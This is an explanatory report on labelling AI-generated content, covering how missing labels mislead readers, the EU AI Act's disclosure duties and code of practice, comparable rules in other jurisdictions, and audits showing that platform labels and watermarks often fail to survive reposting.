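The 30% labelling rate is invented, but it is close to a measured rate. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of four platforms in which 33% of the deepfakes examined carried platform labels. The table shows what happens at other labelling rates.

| Share of AI-made posts with a label | Unlabelled posts | AI-made posts among them | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
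|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 33% | 901 | 201 | 22% |
| 50% | 850 | 150 | 18% |
| 75% | 775 | 75 | 10% |
| 90% | 730 | 30 | 4% |

If 30% of posts are AI-made and 33% of those are labelled, a missing label lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only from 30% to 22%. If 90% of AI-made posts are labelled, the chance falls to about 4%. Many people would accept that risk when treating an unlabelled holiday picture as real, but perhaps not for a picture of a bombing.

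The required labelling rate also rises with the amount of AI content. To keep the reader's error below 5%, platforms would have to label about 88% of AI-made posts in this feed, or about 96% if AI made 600 of the 1,000 posts. If platforms labelled 90% of AI-made posts but reposting removed half of the labels, the effective rate would be 45%, and about one in five unlabelled posts would again be AI-made.

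All this assumes that AI-made posts are equally likely to be labelled whatever their purpose. People who set out to deceive have the most reason to leave the label off. Suppose that 60 of the 300 AI-made posts are deliberate fakes and that all 99 labels go to harmless posts. Fakes then make up 6% of the whole feed but 6.7% of the unlabelled posts. A reader who trusts unlabelled posts more is mistaken in this case, because the missing label makes a fake slightly more likely.

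### Telling readers that labelling is incomplete

The simplest remedy is to warn people that many AI-made posts have no label, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that in earlier work the implied truth effect survived an explanation of the labelling policy. This seems to refer to the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where participants learned that unstamped headlines were either true or unchecked. Even so, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified.

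But the same instructions told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. With coverage that high, a missing stamp was evidence that a headline was true. Each participant saw 16 true and 4 false headlines without a stamp, so an unstamped headline was 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for the whole set. People who favoured the unstamped headlines were right to do so, even if many misunderstood why. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a platform told users that it had missed two-thirds of AI images.

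Höltervennhoff and colleagues first told participants only that the platform added a label if an image "might be generated using AI". After the judging, they explained that the system could make mistakes and then asked whether some AI images had lacked a label. In the group with perfect labelling, 67.3% thought so, although every AI image had been labelled. The question invited that answer, but the result suggests that people readily accept that labels are incomplete once someone raises the possibility. Whether they remember this while scrolling is untested. A notice that gives a number, such as "we label about one in three AI images", would at least let careful readers do the calculation above.

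### Credit lines on every post

A platform could instead attach information to every post about how it was made, so that none is left unlabeled. LeeYouk built a prototype feed that works this way. Creators list the AI techniques they used and why, and can attach the original image, the prompts and a drawing of the altered area. A detector then checks the image. Each post shows that the uploader disclosed AI use, that the detector flagged possible AI use, or that neither happened.

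LeeYouk tested the prototype on 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States, using posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers generally understood the credits, and 14 of the 15 said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. They also judged the disclosure separately from the image. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the image. This is better than the over-reliance in the larger experiment, because an honest account of how someone made an image is not evidence that the scene took place.

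The credits were often wrong. One creator listed audio clean-up as the technique for three still images. For a picture that came with no original, nine creators attached a source image anyway, and three linked to chat records from other tasks. These creators had no reason to lie, but a dishonest one could invent the details, just as a fabricated news site could invent a box explaining its reporting.

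The detector doesn't solve this. In LeeYouk's own test on 400 images, it caught 73% of fully AI-generated images but only 35% of those that AI had partly edited, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of real ones. If no creator in the 1,000-post example disclosed anything and the detector caught AI images at its overall average rate of 54%, about 800 posts would carry the message that nothing had been detected, and about 17% of those would be AI-made. This is hardly better than a missing label at the 50% rate, and readers may find an explicit all-clear more persuasive than no label. The study could not test whether they do, because it used only AI images that the detector had already caught.

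The study had only 30 participants and no comparison group using an ordinary feed, so it can't show how much credit lines change belief. It does show that the work of disclosure would fall on creators. Seven of the 15 creators found it time-consuming, and eight thought detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future.

### Marking authentic news

Publishers could also mark genuine reporting instead of labeling AI content. Honest newsrooms would want such a mark, whereas an AI label can reduce readers' trust in them.

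The closest experimental evidence comes from a third group in the sharing experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines and "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false ones. As the model had predicted, the boost for unstamped headlines disappeared. Willingness to share them fell below the level in the group that saw no stamps, and it fell more for true headlines (from 40.9% to 35.2%) than for false ones (from 29.8% to 26.9%).

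A small, honest newsroom such as the *Eastmere Courier* that couldn't afford the software or membership needed for the mark would look worse next to marked competitors, though its reporting had not changed. How much worse it should look depends on how common the mark is. If 20% of the 700 human-made posts in the earlier example carried one, 35% of unmarked posts would be AI-made, only slightly more than the 30% for the feed as a whole. Readers would have little reason to hold a missing mark against a publisher until most genuine publishers had adopted it.

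Pennycook and colleagues' stamp also meant that fact-checkers had confirmed the story. Marks that certify origin give much less assurance. YouTube shows the notice "Captured with a camera" on some videos when their Content Credentials, the signed record of how a file was made, support it. That notice could be accurate on an old video with a false title. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which people confused the credibility of this kind of record with the credibility of the content. Their own participants believed false captions more often when a real photograph had no AI label. A positive notice might well strengthen that mistake. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" label but did not test one.

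### Teaching readers about generative AI

Training could reduce readers' dependence on labels, but a short explanation of what AI can do seems to make people doubt true news as well. Tulin and colleagues tested this in November 2023 on 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a video of about two minutes showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged four genuine news items and four false ones made with AI, each with a headline and a picture.

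People who had watched the disinformation video were roughly four percentage points more likely to call an item fake. The increase was about the same for genuine and false news, and they became no better at telling the two apart, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.12 for the group that had watched nothing (0 again means guessing). The art video had a smaller, non-significant effect in the same direction. Many viewers of the disinformation video wrote that it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

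The video warned viewers but gave no advice on how to check a story, and its effect was modest. Tulin and colleagues cite research in which lessons with specific tips improved people's judgement. Those lessons also lowered belief in genuine news, but less than in false news. Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder about deepfakes similarly made people doubt a genuine recording.

Teaching readers to check the source and look for the same story elsewhere, as Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute recommends, is more promising. This works equally well whether platforms label 33% or 90% of AI content, and it addresses whether the claim is true rather than how the picture was made. A parent in Eastmere could ring the school or look for a statement from the water company. However, none of these experiments measured how such a lesson affects belief. The method can also fail, because in the first hours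 of a disaster there may be no other report to find, and a search may turn up several sites that copied the same false story.

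## Who has to disclose AI-generated content, and who is exempt?

How much readers can infer from a missing label depends on who has to add one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has given separate duties to two groups. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in the content those systems produce. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use the systems, must tell the public when they publish certain kinds of AI content. A company that builds an image generator and uses it in its own advertising has both duties. Somebody who only passes on another person's AI content has neither duty.

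### Machine-readable marks

Article 50(2) applies to systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. It covers free and open-source systems as well as paid ones, and companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there. The provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark that nobody can check does not comply. The marks and the detector must also be effective, reliable, robust to ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, and able to work with other companies' systems. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

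Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or output that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. The Commission's examples of exempt output include spelling corrections, translations, transcripts and minor colour adjustments. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change a text's style and meaning.

Some marks go further than the law requires. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Anthropic began marking the text its model Claude produces worldwide on 2 August. The mark appears even when Claude has only corrected someone's grammar, because a watermark applied while the model writes can't distinguish a full draft from a small correction. Anthropic tells users that a mark means Claude may have processed the text, and that unmarked text may still come from AI. A reporter who wrote every word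 of a story and had Claude proofread it could publish marked text.

Readers learn nothing from these marks until somebody runs a check. The Commission accepts this, and holds that the provider must inform a person when that person decides to check an item. A parent in Eastmere who receives the story about lead in the school taps as pasted text may be unable to check it, because companies that follow the EU's code of practice may limit their plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers.

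### Visible labels on deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The legal definition is broader than the everyday one and covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. If a company published the eight-second newscast about Eastmere's taps, it would therefore need a label even though the anchor, school and town are invented, and even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone.

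Accurate news can need a label too, because a recording can be inauthentic even when its content is true. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper podcast that discusses the news using AI clones of its regular presenters' voices. Substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may also require a label, but colour correction generally doesn't.

Deployers have a lighter duty for art, satire and fiction. They must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The audience must be able to tell that the work is satirical or fictional, and news reporting does not qualify. If a video is partly creative and partly informative, the ordinary duty applies. A professional who made a joke newscast like the one in which Canada declares war on the United States might struggle to qualify for the lighter rule, because that clip revealed the joke only in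 its last second.

People must be able to see or hear the label without a tool, and no later than when they first encounter the content. A line in a website's terms of use is not enough. A disclosure at the start of a video may not be enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

### Visible labels on text

Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. A small private group chat doesn't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and the environment, and they can be local, such as lead in a town's school taps.

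The Commission's examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and a weather institute's AI-written storm warning on social media. Novels are exempt, and so is advertising copy that makes no claims about matters such as health or safety.

A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it is also exempt from the labelling duty, because nobody has published it. The exemption covers the chatbot answers that many people now use for news, but the provider must still mark them and make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. If the *Eastmere Courier* pasted the same answer onto its website without checking it, the newspaper would have to label it.

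### The exception for reviewed text

A publisher can leave the label off AI-written text if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption applies no matter how much of the text AI wrote.

The Commission's guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to review the substance of the text and at least check its facts. An editor must have the power to change or reject it. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the publisher loses the exception. The publisher should also put the name and contact details of whoever is responsible somewhere easy to find.

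Suppose AI has written the whole of the *Courier*'s article about the taps. Whether it needs a label depends on what happens next:

| What the *Courier* does | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| An editor confirms the test results with the inspectors, checks the other facts and approves the article. The publisher takes responsibility and gives its contact details. | No |
| The website posts the article automatically. | Yes |
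| An editor corrects the spelling and approves the article without checking its facts. | Yes |
| An editor checks and approves the article, and AI then rewrites parts of it. | Yes |
| An editor checks and approves the article, and the page adds a realistic AI-made video of the inspection. | The video does, but the text doesn't |

The words and layout could be identical in the first two cases. In the last case, the exception doesn't apply because it covers only text, so an editor's approval never removes the duty to label a deepfake.

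A good argument for the exception is that it rewards newsrooms for checking AI-generated articles, by letting them publish without a label that would make readers trust them somewhat less. Readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody supervised the AI, so the label could mislead them about an article that an editor had checked line by line. The exception also makes somebody answerable for mistakes, which a label doesn't do.

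The main argument against the exception is that it lets publishers keep quiet about their use of AI, which most of Toff and Simon's participants wanted news organisations to disclose. Because of the exception, readers can't tell whether a reporter wrote an unlabelled news article, AI wrote it and an editor checked it, or the publisher broke the law by not labelling it.

Stan objects that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label while a person's own proofread text gets a watermark. Both can happen, but labelling and watermarking are separate duties. The provider adds the invisible watermark, and the AI-written article should carry one too. A person who proofreads a text with Claude doesn't have to label it for readers.

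A more serious weakness is that publishers judge for themselves whether their review was good enough. The audit of American newspapers found made-up claims in AI-written articles that careful fact-checking would probably have caught, though the EU rule did not apply to those newspapers. Naming an editor is also weak evidence of review, since the *South Florida Standard* invented one. Regulators can ask a publisher to explain its labelling practices, but they will often need a reason to investigate first.

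The exception is therefore reasonable for newsrooms that do check, and its value to readers depends on enforcement they can't see.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires clear labels but does not specify how they should look. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies that detail. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, after drafting that began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no legal duties.

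The code has some legal weight because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law, and regulators will focus on whether they keep its commitments. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

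The visible label consists mainly of the capital letters "AI". Anyone may use the free EU icon, which follows this design, or an equivalent. The code encourages signatories, but does not require them, to say whether AI generated or modified the content and what it changed. That detail could reduce the trust a careful publisher loses, since readers who see only "AI" have to guess how it was used.

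Signatories embed the label in the content itself, so that it stays with the file, or use an equivalent such as an overlay that a platform displays on top of the content. A downloaded file probably wouldn't include the overlay. Deepfake videos show the label at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly so that screenshots and clips are more likely to include it. Audio deepfakes start with a short spoken notice. On an article, the label goes at or near the top, for example by the headline, so text copied from the middle won't include it.

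Under the code, images, audio, video and text stored in a document file should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark as machine-readable marks. Plain text can't carry metadata, so one mark is enough, and very short text needs none. Signatories also try to preserve the metadata already in files that people upload to their systems, and they prohibit users from deliberately removing it.

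In the code, "will" indicates a measure that signatories must take to comply, while "encouraged" indicates an optional one. The code only encourages signatories that run a social media platform or a search engine to preserve the metadata in AI content. It also only encourages publishers to work with platforms and other distributors to keep labels in place.

News organisations can use the exception for reviewed text more easily because media companies covered by the European Media Freedom Act may rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). This avoids telling editors how to do their jobs and protects them from second-guessing by a regulator. It also assumes that these procedures catch errors, although journalists don't always follow them.

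By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). 103 had signed the section on marks and 219 the section on labels, so 56 had signed both. Those that signed the section on marks include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, but the image generator Midjourney is not on the list. The news outlets that signed the section on labels are mostly Lithuanian and Greek, such as Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia.gr. There may be so few because a newspaper that reviews all its AI text and publishes no deepfakes has little to gain from signing.

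In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the Commission interprets the law, including what counts as a deepfake or a proper review. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle these questions.

### The December deadline and the fines

The duties to label deepfakes and public-interest text applied in full from 2 August 2026. The duty to add machine-readable marks applied from the same date to AI systems that reached the market on or after it, but a later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of older systems until 2 December. The guidelines limit this extra time to the marks, though an earlier explanation on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page could give the impression that deployers had it too.

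The extension ended on schedule on 2 December. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) announced the new marking duties on the day. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect that day. As of 5 December, the marking duty had covered older systems for three days, which is too short to judge compliance or expect a fine.

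The rules aren't retroactive, so deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, and neither does AI text already published by then. AI text written earlier but published after that date does need one. People will therefore keep coming across older AI content without labels.

Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. This protects start-ups but weakens the deterrent for sites that imitate local newspapers. A site that took in €100,000 a year could be fined at most €3,000. National regulators would also have to find the owner first, and owners of these sites often hide their identities.

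### Private individuals and people who repost

The AI Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers. The European Commission gives the example of an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media, so the exemption can cover public posts. It doesn't cover someone who regularly earns money from the activity or acts on behalf of a business. The operator of a YouTube channel that makes fake newscasts for advertising revenue has to label them. An Eastmere resident who makes one such video out of anger at the council apparently doesn't, although the company that supplied the video generator still has to mark the file.

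Before the Commission issued its final guidelines, the law firm William Fry read the exemption more narrowly. It argued that the exemption would not cover a deepfake of a local politician shared on social media to criticise the politician's decisions, because the deepfake could influence public debate. The final guidelines don't repeat that example in their discussion of private use, but they require exempt use to be both personal and non-professional. A court could still decide that political campaigning is not purely personal.

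People who repost AI-generated content are not covered by the law because they aren't deployers. A deployer is somebody who uses an AI system, and sharing a finished video doesn't count as using one. This applies to professionals too. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake made by a member of the public is not its deployer, though media law or professional codes may require a label. Platforms that only host or transmit other people's content aren't deployers either. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it.

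Suppose a company publishes a properly labelled AI newscast about Eastmere's taps. A viewer saves it, trims off the part with the label and posts it in a parents' group, where 5,000 people see an unlabelled deepfake. Nobody has broken Article 50. The company must take reasonable steps with its distribution partners but isn't expected to pursue strangers, and the viewer and the platform aren't deployers.

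### Laws that reach later copies

The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one way to reduce these risks. It covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, no matter who uploaded them. But because the markings are only one option, a platform could argue that other measures work just as well.

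The Commission's 2024 election guidelines for these platforms recommend labelling deepfakes and keeping the labels in place when users reshare content. This directly addresses the Eastmere problem, at least for copies shared within one platform. But the guidelines are not binding, and they concern elections, so a false story about drinking water would often fall outside them.

California places a firmer duty on platforms, but only for content that carries provenance data (information about a file's origin) when it is uploaded. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer users a visible one. The act does not cover text. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed the start of that law from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users. From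 1 January 2027, these platforms must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it is present and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip such data from uploaded files, as far as this is technically feasible. A platform has nothing to show if the data was lost before upload, for instance because somebody took a screenshot.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to both AI generation services and the platforms where users upload content. The services must add visible labels to certain kinds of content, including text, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and add a notice if it shows that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no such metadata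 or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

Users in China must declare the AI content they post, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels. These duties apply to private individuals, whom the EU exempts. Unlike a plain "AI" label, the three notices show how strong the evidence is that content is AI-generated, though readers may not notice the difference while scrolling.

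India's amended rules for online platforms took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic AI-made or altered audio, images and video, but not text on its own. Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently, embed permanent metadata where feasible, and prevent users from removing either. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are AI-made, use technical measures to check the answers, and label uploads that are AI-made.

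The Chinese and Indian systems rely partly on users' declarations, which can be dishonest or, as in LeeYouk's test, mistaken. They otherwise rely on platforms' detection software, and audits have found that platforms miss much of the AI content they should label.

None of these laws sets special rules for newsrooms, as the EU's exception does, but a New York bill would if passed. As introduced in early 2026, the NY FAIR News Act would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially produced, and to have a person with editorial control review AI-made content before publication. The *Courier* would have to check the article and label it too, whereas under EU law careful review removes the need for a label. Readers would learn about AI use at every outlet that obeyed, but newsrooms would not be rewarded for careful review as they are in the EU. The bill could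 also face a court challenge, because the US Constitution limits the government's power to tell newspapers what to print.

The table shows who has to act at each stage. "Reposting" means sharing a copy of content that somebody else made.

| Rules | Creation | Publication | Reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them | Professional deployers label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest; private individuals are exempt | Nobody; platforms are encouraged to keep marks and labels |
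| EU Digital Services Act | Nobody | The largest platforms reduce risks to society, with prominent markings as one option | The same; non-binding election guidelines recommend keeping labels |
| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Large providers add hidden disclosures to images, audio and video | From 2027, large platforms show standard provenance data | From 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip that data |
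| China, 2025 measures | AI services add visible labels and metadata | Users declare AI content; platforms check it and add notices | Platforms check copies too; nobody may maliciously remove labels |
| India, 2026 rules | Companies that offer AI tools label realistic audio, images and video and embed metadata | Users declare AI content; large platforms check and label it | The same checks apply to new uploads; companies must not let users remove labels |
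| New York bill, as introduced | Nobody | News organisations review AI-made content and label what AI substantially produced | Nobody |

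## Do labels on images and video survive reposting?

Labels on images and video usually don't survive reposting. When someone saves an AI-made video and posts it elsewhere, the copy lacks the first platform's label and most of the metadata that could alert the next platform. A watermark in the picture itself is most likely to survive. The EU's AI Act doesn't require people who only repost AI content to label it, so the next platform often has to rely on the marks still in the copy.

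### One clip, five stages

Suppose a company uses Google's Gemini to make the eight-second newscast about lead in Eastmere's tap water. The generated file carries three marks. Its Content Credentials, the signed metadata, record that an AI tool made it. SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, is a pattern in the picture that software can detect. A small Gemini sign in the corner is visible to anyone who looks for it.

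The company posts the clip on Instagram, whose software finds the marks and displays an AI label with the post. Instagram stores the label in its own records, not in the video, and the app shows it as a line of text.

A viewer then saves the clip. The saved file has no label and probably no Content Credentials, because platforms usually drop the metadata when they convert uploads into their own formats. It still has SynthID and the Gemini sign. When the viewer posts the copy on X, the software there has no metadata to read and may not look for SynthID, so the post may go unlabelled unless the viewer discloses that the clip is AI-generated.

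Finally, a parent takes a screenshot of the X post and sends it to a group chat. The screenshot is a new image that shows whatever was on the screen and has no record of where it came from.

| Stage | Platform's label | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File from the generator | None yet | Present if the provider adds it | Present if the provider adds it | Present on some tools' output |
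| First platform | Appears if the platform finds a mark or the uploader declares AI | The platform may read it, then usually drops it | Usually stays | Stays |
| Saved copy | Stays behind | Mostly gone, though TikTok adds its own | Usually stays | Stays |
| Second platform | Depends on what the platform finds or the uploader declares | Usually nothing left to read | Helps only if the platform checks for it | Stays |
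| Screenshot | Only if it is in the frame | Gone | May survive, but cropping and compression can defeat the detector | Only if it is in the frame |

The first three rows come from a test of real uploads and downloads. None of the audits described here tested reposting a saved copy or taking a screenshot, so the last two rows are inferred from how each mark works.

### What platforms label at the first upload

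Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the most detailed test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make nine images and eight videos of a person walking down a street. They checked each file for marks, then posted all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos to YouTube. They posted from an empty account with standard settings and looked for a label 24 hours later.

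The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Six of Instagram's labels and one of YouTube's appear to have been visible only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. If so, Instagram put a label in plain view on 8 of its 17 posts.

Of the 17 files, 15 carried marks that software could read, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. Labelling depended heavily on which tool made the file. Every platform labelled every Gemini file. TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and from X's Grok, and X missed the image from Meta AI. Only one of seven uploads from the Chinese generator Kling got a label, although its files carried AI metadata.

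Instagram also labelled an image made with Luma, and YouTube labelled a Luma video. Luma's files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, so both platforms must have used something other than metadata. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 without explaining how it works.

Two earlier audits by Indicator found lower labelling rates. In October 2025, Indicator reported posting 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

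In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
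| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

*Share of AI-made uploads that the platform labelled.*

Labelling probably improved between the two tests, but the table can't show by how much. The tests used different generators, and Indicator found that results also depended on the device it uploaded from. With 17 files, two or three chance results would move a platform's score by more than ten percentage points, and the gap between TikTok and X could be due to chance.

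Some of the failures in March came from inconsistent metadata. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, found that generators recorded an image's AI origin in different places. Meta AI wrote it in an ordinary photo-metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put it inside Content Credentials, in two different versions of the format. Instagram apparently checked only the photo field and LinkedIn only the Content Credentials. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's version. An image could therefore carry a valid record of its origin and still go unlabelled.

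IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places, which would take them very little effort. In the September results, Instagram labelled files from OpenAI and Google, which suggests that it had started reading Content Credentials by then.

### What a saved copy keeps

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded copies and repeated their checks on them. They could save videos from Instagram, images from X, and both from TikTok. They had to use YouTube's creator tools to download from that platform, and ordinary viewers don't have those tools.

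Most of the original marks were gone after reposting, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools read. These tools check for signals such as SynthID, which is embedded in the image itself and so doesn't depend on the platform keeping the metadata.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the file, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. A clip saved from TikTok could therefore reach the next platform with a new record that it contains AI-made material, even if the original record was lost. Some YouTube files also had Content Credentials. The other two platforms did not include their labels in the files, although the European Commission's election guidelines recommend keeping labels on reshared content.

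The paper doesn't report how many copies kept a readable mark, but for the original marks it was probably well below half. Before the uploads, Google's check had found SynthID, the mark that lasts longest, in only 4 of the 17 files (both Gemini files and the images from OpenAI and Runway).

Platforms have made less progress on keeping metadata than on adding labels. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported posting one clip from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. A year later, platforms in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues labelled most uploads but still removed most of the marks.

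### How many re-uploads would get a label

These results allow a rough estimate of how many copies of a clip would be labeled. If half of all saved copies keep a mark that the next platform can read, and platforms label 61% of the files that have one, then 500 of 1,000 re-uploads would have a readable mark and 305 (about 30%) would get a label. If people saved those 1,000 posts and uploaded them again, 250 would still have a readable mark and about 15% would get a label.

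The general formula is 0.61 × *s*ⁿ, where *s* is the share of copies that keep a readable mark each time people save and repost the clip, and *n* is the number of times they have done so.

| Copies that keep a readable mark each time | First upload | First re-upload | Second re-upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61% | 15% | 4% |
| 50% | 61% | About 30% | 15% |
| 90% | 61% | 55% | 49% |

*Share of posts with a label.*

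The 50% is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result is very sensitive to it. Several other assumptions matter too:

- The calculation treats every surviving mark as equally useful, but a copy that has kept only a hidden watermark is harder to recognise than one with its metadata intact. None of the four platforms names SynthID among its detection methods. This makes the estimate too high.
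- It assumes that each round of copying removes marks at the same rate. A watermark that has survived one conversion may well survive the next, so the figure for the second re-upload could be too low.
- It leaves out people who declare AI use themselves. They supply about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, but someone who has merely found a clip may not know that AI made it.
- It ignores detection that works without marks, such as YouTube's, and it ignores people who strip marks on purpose.

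The 61% also includes the seven uploads from Luma, which had no machine-readable mark. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, and the first re-upload figure rises to about 33%.

By this calculation, preserving labels when clips are reposted would help more than labelling more of the originals. Raising the labelling rate from 61% to 100% would increase the share of labelled re-uploads only from 30% to 50%, because half the copies would still arrive without a mark. If every platform wrote its label into the file, as TikTok does, and every other platform read it reliably, the share would stay at 61% or above however often people reposted the clip, except for copies such as screenshots, which lose the metadata whatever the platform does.

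### Deepfakes that people actually see

Test uploads come straight from the generator, but posts in an ordinary feed may have passed through several accounts and editing apps, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined existing posts. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen of the keywords were for subjects where fakes could do public harm, such as "war", "explosion" and "migrants", and five were for AI itself, such as "deepfake".

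Three researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, drawn equally from the four platforms, and judged 75 to be deepfakes under the Commission's definition. Of the 43 deepfakes found by searching for the riskier subjects, 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. Labels were considerably more common on AI-made posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also more willing to declare that a post is AI-made.

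The deepfakes included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians. Among those with view data, the median post had 160,000 views. Two to four weeks later, the platforms or the people who posted them had deleted 4 of the 75.

Visible marks did little to make up for missing labels. Of 141 posts made with AI or 3D graphics, 31 had a watermark or another disclosure in the picture, but 25 of those also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. On 14 of the 31, the only mark in the picture was the small Gemini sign in the corner, which many viewers would miss or not recognise.

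The 33% happens to be close to the 30% in the calculation above, but it doesn't confirm it. Nobody knows how often people had copied these posts, and some of the labels came from creators. The audit has other limits:

- The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts that they had classed as unclear or genuine did carry an AI label. If the best fakes are also the least likely to have labels, the true labelling rate is lower than 33%.
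- They often disagreed before discussing a post. In the main round, two researchers gave the same answer on whether a post was a deepfake 84% of the time.
- The keywords and the platforms' recommendations shaped the sample, so the results don't describe each platform as a whole.
- The upload test used one prompt and one account on one day.
- The audit didn't count fakes that platforms had already removed, which may be where some of their effort goes.

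Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether a platform is breaking EU law, because platforms may choose other ways to reduce risks.

Platforms' own reports don't show whether labels survive reposting. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts with an "AI info" label that users have seen or clicked on, but not the AI posts that Meta missed. Many smaller platforms have no AI-specific rules to audit. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that about a third had no policy specifically on AI-made content.

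### Checking a copy with a company's detector

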